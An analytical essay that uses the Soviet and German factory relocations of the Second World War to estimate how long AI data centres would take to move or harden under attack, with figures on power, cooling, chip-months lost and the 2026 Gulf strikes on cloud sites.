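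Nobody seems to have used the moves of 1941 and 1944 as evidence about AI. Writers on AI deterrence take their historical examples mostly from the Cold War. Applying the wartime record to data centres is therefore an inference. The record is a better guide to which stage of a move would be slowest than to how many months each stage would take.

### A factory and a data centre, part by part

| Part of a wartime factory | Counterpart in a data centre | Easier or harder to move? |
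|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | Chips, mounted in racks | Easier to carry, but easier to damage |
| Workshops | Data halls with built-in cooling | Harder |
| Local power supply | Grid connection and transformers | Much harder |
| Railway deliveries | Network links | Easier for serving users, harder for training |
| Stocks of parts | Saved models and data | Much easier |
| Thousands of workers | A small operating staff | Easier |

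Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory have estimated the size of eleven frontier data centres in the United States and China, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. They estimate that Project Rainier, an Indiana site shared by Amazon and the AI company Anthropic, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors. A standard cabinet holds 32, so the site would fill about 14,700 cabinets. If a lorry could carry ten cabinets, about 1,500 loads would move all the computing equipment. In 1941, Soviet planners allotted 14,090 railway wagons to the four southern tank plants, and each wagon could hold far more than one cabinet.

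These loads would be so valuable that a government short of lorries would still find some to carry them. Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, is priced at $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. At that price, a cabinet drawing 50 kilowatts accounts for about $1.5 million, including its share of the buildings and power equipment.

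Chips are also more fragile than machine tools. Before moving liquid-cooled racks, crews would have to drain them and disconnect thousands of cables. They would then have to reconnect and test everything at the new site.

Many existing data centres could not house relocated AI racks. A rack of AI chips uses between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and anything above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling. Help Net Security reports that older data centres, designed for less power per rack, would need rebuilding first. In 1941 evacuated plants restarted fastest when they joined factories already making similar products, though the ball-bearing plant at Kuibyshev made do with stables. A relocated data centre would need a site already equipped for similar racks.

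Power is the biggest difference from the 1940s. Project Rainier draws about 751 megawatts, and OpenAI and Oracle's site at Abilene, Texas, draws about 295. The power station at Bezymyanka, which the Soviet government assigned to the evacuated aircraft plants, had a planned capacity of 150 megawatts. Soviet power stations generated an average of about 3,300 megawatts in 1942, so Project Rainier would have taken nearly a quarter of the country's electricity.

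A receiving site of this size needs high-voltage lines, and large transformers to reduce the voltage of the power they deliver. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and in 2025 buyers commonly waited two years or more for one. Crews could move the old site's transformers, but that would shut down the old site, and the new one would still need hundreds of megawatts of spare grid capacity.

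Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which has to go somewhere. Water absorbs about 4.2 megajoules per cubic metre for each degree it warms. To carry away 751 megawatts with water that warms by 10 °C, pumps would have to move

751 ÷ (4.2 × 10) ≈ 18 cubic metres a second.

Cooling water can be reused, but its heat must eventually reach the air, a river or the sea. An underground data centre would therefore need large cooling equipment on the surface or a protected supply of water. The Goldfisch engine works, in a mine near Heidelberg, had the same weakness because it depended on power and water from outside.

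The wartime factories' dependence on transport carries over less well. A working data centre doesn't need daily trainloads of steel or engines, and it sends its output by cable, so the railway failures that crippled Germany's dispersed aircraft firms in early 1945 would have done it little harm. Companies can also run a finished model across many sites, because each request needs only a small group of chips.

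Training a new model is harder to split between sites than ordinary use. Thousands of chips each do part of a calculation, then exchange results before starting the next step. Suppose the calculation takes ten seconds and the exchange takes one second inside a single building. If slower links between sites stretch the exchange to ten seconds, each step takes 20 seconds instead of 11, and the same chips train at 55 percent of their former speed. Developers can reduce this loss by exchanging results less often, but dispersal would probably still slow training more than it would slow ordinary use.

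### Slack capacity and emergency powers

German aircraft output rose during dispersal partly because most plants had been working a single shift and could add a second. AI companies can't raise output this way, because they already try to keep their expensive chips busy day and night. A state could still free some capacity by taking chips from other users, as both wartime governments took factories from civilian production.

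A firm preparing to move in 1944 could also build up a stock of wings or engines. Nobody can store computing in this way, but a developer can save a partly trained model and continue training it elsewhere. In a planned move, the developer would then lose only the time the chips were off. The developer could send copies of the model and its data ahead over a network and keep using the old site until the new one was ready.

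Staffing should be less of a problem than in 1941, when many plants left most of their workers behind, because a data centre needs far fewer people to run it than a factory does. Setting it up, however, takes many electricians and pipefitters. If a state tried to move several data centres at once, they would compete for these workers and for transformers, much as the evacuated Soviet plants competed for wagons.

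The wartime governments could also commandeer buildings, direct workers and use forced labour, which a democracy at peace cannot do. With excavators and tunnelling machines, a modern state would not need forced labour to dig as fast as Germany did. But it would normally have to negotiate contracts, obtain permits and persuade companies to stop profitable work. An open threat of war might remove many of these obstacles, but a state trying to move data centres secretly before a crisis could hardly announce emergency powers.

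### How the deterrence debate treats hardening and dispersal

Whether a state could protect its data centres is one of the main disagreements about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the theory that rivals will sabotage any bid for sole control of superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that hardening would probably fail. Above-ground data centres cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as an ordinary build, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. If the project later needed ten times as many chips, enlarging the underground site would be prohibitively difficult.

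Burying the chips would also not protect them from hackers or disloyal employees, and a rival could still sabotage the site during the years of construction or threaten something unrelated to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that even a rumour of hardening could frighten a rival.

The estimate of three to five times is close to Messerschmitt's plans, which allowed four times as long for the underground plant at Kematen as for the forest factory at Gauting. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the forest factory was little more than a group of sheds and any serious construction project would have taken much longer. In a data centre, much of the work is installing electrical and cooling equipment, which may take about as long in a finished tunnel as in an ordinary hall. That would make the ratio smaller, unless removing heat from underground proved especially difficult.

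In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that attacks on data centres would reliably stop a project. They point out that a country could rebuild a destroyed data centre or continue training elsewhere. It might also spread the training over several sites, conceal a data centre or put it underground. They describe an alternative strategy in which the United States would harden its AI development, make it hard for rivals to observe and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than relying on mutual sabotage without clear red lines.

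Someone who evidently worked on the original theory replied under their article, conceding that developers may eventually need less centralised computing and that states may harden their sites. The writer argues that states which value mutual vulnerability could agree to keep their compute centralised and unhardened anyway. That would help only if each side could tell whether the other was complying. Germany's forest factories show how hard this can be from the air, but they were small wooden buildings, and a data centre drawing hundreds of megawatts would be much more conspicuous.

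In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later considered whether hardened sites and distributed training would let the United States keep developing AI under attack. They might, but compute is now very centralised, and protecting it would take time and money that could allow China to catch up. Dispersal would also be a poor defence against nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which could damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. He thinks a few such explosions could set AI development back by years. Dispersed data centres on a shared power grid would have the same weakness as Germany's dispersed factories, which relied on the same railways.

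Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be disempowered, a 60 percent chance that it would then begin attacks, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that the whole theory correctly describes what would happen. These estimates are personal judgements, and hardening is only one of several considerations behind the third.

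A published model estimates how much attacks on American and Chinese compute would delay each country in reaching superintelligence. It starts from forecasts of each country's compute and of software improvements, which reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. It then removes some of the country's compute and calculates the resulting delay.

In the model, destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing compute causes surprisingly little delay, because the country will soon add much more. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and plans to double its total each year. If an attack destroys 90 units but construction continues as planned, the country has 110 units after one year instead of 200, and 310 after two years instead of 400. The shortfall shrinks from 45 percent of the planned total to about 23 percent.

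Destroying the factories that make and package the chips causes a much longer delay, provided it happens early enough. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, though, no scenario gives a delay of more than three years, even if the attacker keeps destroying 90 percent of new compute every month. Overall, the paper suggests a delay of roughly one to five years. An attack would probably have to hit several dozen targets to cause a delay of several years.

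The defender can also recover much of the loss by taking over compute from other companies. In one version, the government gives nine-tenths of the surviving compute to the leading developer, which uses all of it for AI research. This almost cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and chip factories. The reassigned chips serve the same purpose as Germany's slack capacity, although they were already in use.

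These results assume that the defender keeps building at the planned rate despite the attacks. The author expects the attacks to scare off private investors, so the government would probably have to pay for the construction. The scenarios differ in how much compute the attacker destroys, whether it also hits chip factories, whether the attacks continue and whether the defender pools its surviving compute. They do not vary how long the defender would take to move or bury its chips.

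If new data centres could replace the old ones within a year or two, a state might have little reason to move its existing chips. It would have much more reason if the chip factories were gone, because its remaining chips would be hard to replace. The Soviet Union was in a similar position with machine tools in 1941.

### The Gulf strikes of 2026

The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres on 1 March 2026 test some of these claims. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, a data-centre standards body, called them the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider. Amazon divides each cloud region into zones of one or more data centres, so that if one zone fails, another can take over. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) at once and damaged one in Bahrain.

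TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard recovery plans failed because two zones were lost at once. The zones were meant to protect against local accidents such as fires and power cuts, and customers were responsible for keeping copies of their data in distant places. Dispersal within a small region therefore gave poor protection against an enemy who could reach all of it.

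After the first Bahrain zone was damaged, Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. According to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, most did so before a second zone failed in April and the whole Bahrain region became unavailable. The two failures were at most about two months apart. Amazon later helped customers who had backups restart elsewhere.

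This evacuation was fast, but it moved only data and software, and it worked because Amazon had spare computers in other countries. A company training a frontier model would need a large free cluster with suitable chips, and in a war between major powers that cluster might also be within range of attack.

The damaged buildings recovered much more slowly. Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon had at one point expected repairs to take several months. On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not recover data and resources held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) adds that work on the other two UAE zones was continuing and that Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

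By comparison, Messerschmitt's Regensburg plant returned to full or scheduled production five months after the raid of August 1943. The Gulf case is only weak evidence that data centres are harder to restore than aircraft factories. The six and a half months may reflect caution as much as technical difficulty, because Amazon was a private company deciding whether to spend money on sites that Iran might hit again, whereas the German government was demanding fighters as soon as possible. Amazon's sites also provided general cloud services, and a cluster of AI chips might take more or less time to repair.

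Soon after the attacks, the UAE government began reconsidering its plan to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus on 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. In September, sources told Reuters that the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country, with some underground. Officials were considering sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, and would probably also use blast-resistant concrete, air defences, and backup power and cooling.

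This is the closest modern parallel to Germany's combination of dispersal and hardening, but so far it mainly concerns buildings not yet built. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is expected to stay where it is, with some protection against air attack. Its builders started work in 2025 and planned to bring the first 200 of its 1,000 megawatts into use in 2026. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan or how much time and money the changes would add. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is proceeding as planned.

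The site's location had not been public, but in April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purporting to show it. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. A gigawatt construction site is hard to hide, and splitting the campus would help only if each smaller site were hard to find or too well protected to be worth attacking.

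### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine also moved factories during an invasion. In March 2022 its government began offering firms in threatened areas free transport west and help finding premises. Roughly 800 firms had moved by early 2023, and about three-quarters were working again. This suggests that a modern state can organise an evacuation quickly without Soviet methods.

But the total has the same weakness as the Soviet counts of evacuated enterprises. Most of the Ukrainian firms were small or medium-sized, and a workshop that can use an ordinary grid connection can move to many places. Moving west also did not protect the firms from power cuts when Russia began large-scale attacks on the electricity system in October 2022. A relocated data centre would be even more exposed to such attacks unless it had its own protected power supply.

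## What times and losses would the wartime record suggest for AI compute?

Moving 100,000 AI chips at the pace of the better wartime relocations would mean losing about four months of their output if a data centre with enough power and cooling was ready for them. The loss would be about seven months if the chips left at once for buildings that still needed power and cooling, and well over two years if they left for underground halls that still had to be dug. These figures are rough, and a shortage of power could make the losses much larger.

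### Wartime times by type of receiving site

| Receiving site | What existed beforehand | Order to first output | Order to normal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built or half built (Nizhny Tagil, Kuibyshev) | A working factory, or one under construction | 2–3 months | 5–6 months at Nizhny Tagil |
| Adapted civilian buildings (German aircraft firms) | Walls and roofs | Unknown | 1–4 months |
| Light new buildings (Gauting) | A road | More than 2 months | Unknown |
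| Adapted tunnels (Mittelwerk) | Tunnels begun in 1936 | 5 months | 12 months |
| New underground works (Kahla, Bavarian bunkers) | An old mine at Kahla | 9 months at Kahla | Never |

Moving into adapted civilian buildings looks quickest, but those times include repairs at the old plants, and some firms had begun to disperse months earlier.

The two-month figure for Kuibyshev excludes most of the building work. According to Military Review, the main construction there began in January 1941, about eleven months before the first aircraft came. Alexei Shakhurin, the commissar for the aircraft industry, still found a group of unfinished buildings when he arrived on 22 October. Builders had not started on the aircraft plant's forge or the engine plant's foundry, but they had laid railway tracks inside some workshops, which made unloading easier.

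Kuibyshev was therefore no faster than Kahla when both are counted from the start of construction. It had an advantage because most of that time had passed before anyone ordered a factory to move there.

### A cluster of 100,000 chips

A cluster of this size is large but not unusual. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centres, lists Colossus 1 in Memphis as having the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024.

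The estimate below covers three destinations: a ready data centre, existing buildings that need new power and cooling, and new underground halls. It measures losses in chip-months, where one chip-month is the work one chip does in a month.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Size of cluster | 100,000 identical chips | Assumption |
| Departure | All chips leave on the day of the order | Assumption |
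| Stoppage, ready data centre | 2 months | Wartime record |
| Stoppage, adapted buildings | 5 months | Current data |
| Stoppage, new underground halls | 29 months | 24 from the wartime record, 5 from current data |
| Recovery, ready or adapted site | 4 months | Wartime record |
| Recovery, underground halls | 6 months | Wartime record |
| Path of recovery | Steady rise from zero | Assumption |
| Chips lost or damaged | None | Assumption |
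| Power supply | Ready as soon as the building is | Assumption |

The two-month stoppage and four-month recovery roughly match those of the Kharkov tank plant. The National Interest's *Look Closely* also puts the interruption in Il-2 deliveries at two months. The six-month underground recovery is the time Mittelwerk took to go from its first rockets to full-time production.

For adapted buildings, the estimate uses Epoch AI's standard allowance of 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which covers fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investment firm's slide deck, quotes xAI as saying that it took only 122 days to turn a former Electrolux factory into a working data centre, Colossus 1, after being told to expect 24 months. Because xAI was describing its own success, five months seems a safer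 figure than four.

The underground figure is the least reliable. It adds the 150 days of fitting out to a rough estimate of two years to build a complete Bavarian bunker, and it may well be too low if *Superintelligence Strategy* is right about how long it would take to bury a data centre.

A steady four-month recovery costs two months of output, so the loss for the ready data centre is

2 + (4 ÷ 2) = 4 months of output

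4 × 100,000 = 400,000 chip-months.

The same calculation gives the other losses. The last column shows what happens if the chips keep working at the old site until two months before the new one opens.

| Destination | Months without output | Months of recovery | Chip-months lost | Chip-months lost if the chips leave late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready data centre | 2 | 4 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Adapted buildings | 5 | 4 | 700,000 | 400,000 |
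| New underground halls | 29 | 6 | 3,200,000 | 500,000 |

Moving the chips late removes most of the difference between the destinations, but the chips would stay exposed for another three months if they were going to adapted buildings, or another 27 months if they were going to underground halls.

Four months is slightly more than the estimated 2.6 to 3.5 months lost at the Kharkov tank plant and, by the end of 1944, at two German engine works. A well-prepared crew might lose less time moving chips. At ten cabinets to a lorry, the cluster would need only about 310 loads, so the journey should take days rather than weeks.

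A ready data centre is much less likely to be standing empty. Ambition Capital's investment newsletter *The Race for the Warm Shell* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that his problem was a lack of "warm shells to plug into", meaning finished buildings with power, rather than the supply of chips. A government could remove another company's chips to make room, but if those chips had nowhere else to go, it would be protecting one cluster by switching off another.

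### One move or four batches

A state could also move the cluster in four batches of 25,000 chips. If each batch stops for two months and recovers over four, it loses 100,000 chip-months, so the total loss is still 400,000. The shortfall at any moment would be smaller, but the move would take longer.

| | All at once | Four batches, two months apart | Four batches, six months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
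| Largest shortfall | 100,000 chips | 62,500 chips | 25,000 chips |
| Last batch restarts | Month 2 | Month 8 | Month 20 |
| Full output returns | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
| Total loss | 400,000 chip-months | 400,000 chip-months | 400,000 chip-months |

With a two-month gap, the shortfall peaks as the third and fourth batches leave. At month four, for example, the third batch has just stopped, the second is only starting up again and the first is at half output, so the shortfall is 25,000 + 25,000 + 12,500 = 62,500.

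The totals match only because each batch is down for as long as the whole cluster would have been. Crews handling a quarter of the equipment at a time might reinstall it faster. If they cut each batch's stoppage to six weeks, the total loss would fall to 350,000 chip-months.

Moving chips in batches suits a company that serves many users, because most of the service can continue. It is less helpful for a training run that needs the whole cluster, because the run would be short of chips for one or two years instead of six months. Moving in batches also takes time, which the Soviet government did not have when it tried to move the Kharkov plants in two halves.

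### Sending new chips to the protected site

An operator would lose the least computing capacity by leaving its old chips running where they are and delivering new ones to the protected site. Similarly, Volkswagen kept its flying-bomb line running in 1944 while Mittelwerk started another underground.

This works well for AI because the stock of computing power grows so quickly. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports an Epoch AI study of 500 AI systems, which found that the number of chips in them and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Computing power therefore grew by a factor of 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 a year. Suppose the owner of the 100,000 chips expands at that rate and sends every new chip to the protected site.

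| Computing power, in today's chips | Old site | Protected site | Share protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the order | 100,000 | 0 | 0% |
| After one year | 100,000 | 156,000 | 61% |
| After two years | 100,000 | 555,000 | 85% |

No chips have been switched off so far. If the owner then moves the old cluster, the loss is still 400,000 chip-months, but that is now only about 0.6 months of the owner's total output. The owner could also leave the old chips exposed and use them for less sensitive work.

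The growth rate comes from leading systems, and a government's whole stock might grow more slowly. But Colossus 1 grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100 equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025. If the added chips had gone to a protected site, that site would have held half the total computing power in less than six months.

But the protected site has to be ready when the chips arrive. At an even rate of delivery, 156,000 chips a year is 13,000 a month. If the site opened six months late, the waiting chips would lose 234,000 chip-months, more than half of what would be lost by moving the old cluster. Sending new deliveries to the site also does little for a state that has to move quickly, because after one month only about 12 percent of its computing power would be there.

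### Power is the input that matters most

Changing the inputs one at a time shows which of them could overturn the estimate. Each row starts from the ready data centre.

| Change | Chip-months lost |
|---|---|
| None | 400,000 |
| Stoppage of one month instead of two | 300,000 |
| Recovery over two months instead of four | 300,000 |
| Recovery over eight months | 600,000 |
| 13 percent of the chips missing for a year | 504,000 |
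| Power arrives one year after the order | 1,400,000 |
| Power arrives four years after the order | 5,000,000 |

By 1 January 1942, 13 percent of the wagons from the Moscow tank plants had not arrived. Even a loss of that size matters far less than a year without electricity.

If the cluster used as much power per chip as Project Rainier's estimated average, it would draw about 160 megawatts. That is close to the planned capacity of the Bezymyanka power station, which was ready for the plants evacuated to Kuibyshev only because construction had begun about three years earlier.

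In the United States, a new connection of this size can take longer than that. Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center* gives an average wait of seven years for 100 megawatts in Northern Virginia. The region is an extreme case because it is the world's largest data-centre market, but The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports queues of more than four years in several major markets. New generation is also slow. American power projects that opened in 2025 took a median of five years from requesting a grid connection to commercial operation, according to Berkeley Lab research cited by Fortune (2026). Some data centres may get a provisional connection sooner, without a guarantee of full service.

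Many developers therefore burn natural gas on site, as the International Energy Agency found in April (Quartz (2026) summarises its report). Oracle chose this for its Stargate campuses so that they could open without waiting for the grid, according to an earlier article in Fortune (2026). But generators have their own queues. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*, a law firm's guide, gives these typical delivery times:

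| Equipment | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 2–4 years |
| Gas and diesel piston engines | 1–3 years |
| Large transformers | 1–3 years |

Electrical Contractor gives a longer wait for transformers, of two to four years. Foley & Lardner also reports that the turbine maker Mitsubishi Power has sold its output through 2028. This backlog may overstate real demand, because buyers have been placing duplicate orders with several suppliers.

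Companies still build large data centres faster than these waits suggest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, while GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives Epoch's range as just over one to about 3.6 years. These times start with construction, and a developer may have applied for power or ordered generators long beforehand. Epoch postpones its estimated opening date if a finished building still lacks power or cooling.

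In an emergency, a government could put its site at the front of every queue and take equipment from other buyers. By Fortune's figure of 750,000 American homes per gigawatt, 160 megawatts would supply about 120,000 homes, so a large country could find the electricity somewhere, but delivering it to the right place is harder. A closed smelter or steelworks with a working high-voltage connection might be a much better destination than a safer site without one.

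### Why two famous cases cannot give a forecast

The Soviet and German relocations are well known partly because both countries went on to produce weapons in enormous numbers. A relocation that ruined an industry would have drawn less attention and perhaps left fewer records, so relying on famous cases probably makes relocation look faster and less damaging than it usually is.

The same problem affects the plants within each case. Only plants that produced something have a date of first output, so an average of known recovery times would leave out the evacuated Soviet factories that were still idle at the end of 1942.

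Other features of the two cases make the times too long. Both countries moved their factories under attack, and a state that prepared in peacetime could avoid many of their mistakes. Selecting famous successes has the opposite effect, and there is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

Adding more plants from the same two countries would add limited evidence. The Soviet plants shared congested railways, a hard winter and one set of officials, so delays at twenty factories are closer to one independent observation than to twenty. A better sample would include China's movement of factories inland after the Japanese invasion of 1937, Japan's dispersal of its aircraft industry near the end of the war, and relocation plans that governments abandoned.

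The wartime record suggests that a move to a site that has power, or can get it within a few months, would mean roughly three to seven months of lost output. The record is not enough to estimate how likely any point in that range is, or how often a move would fall outside it.
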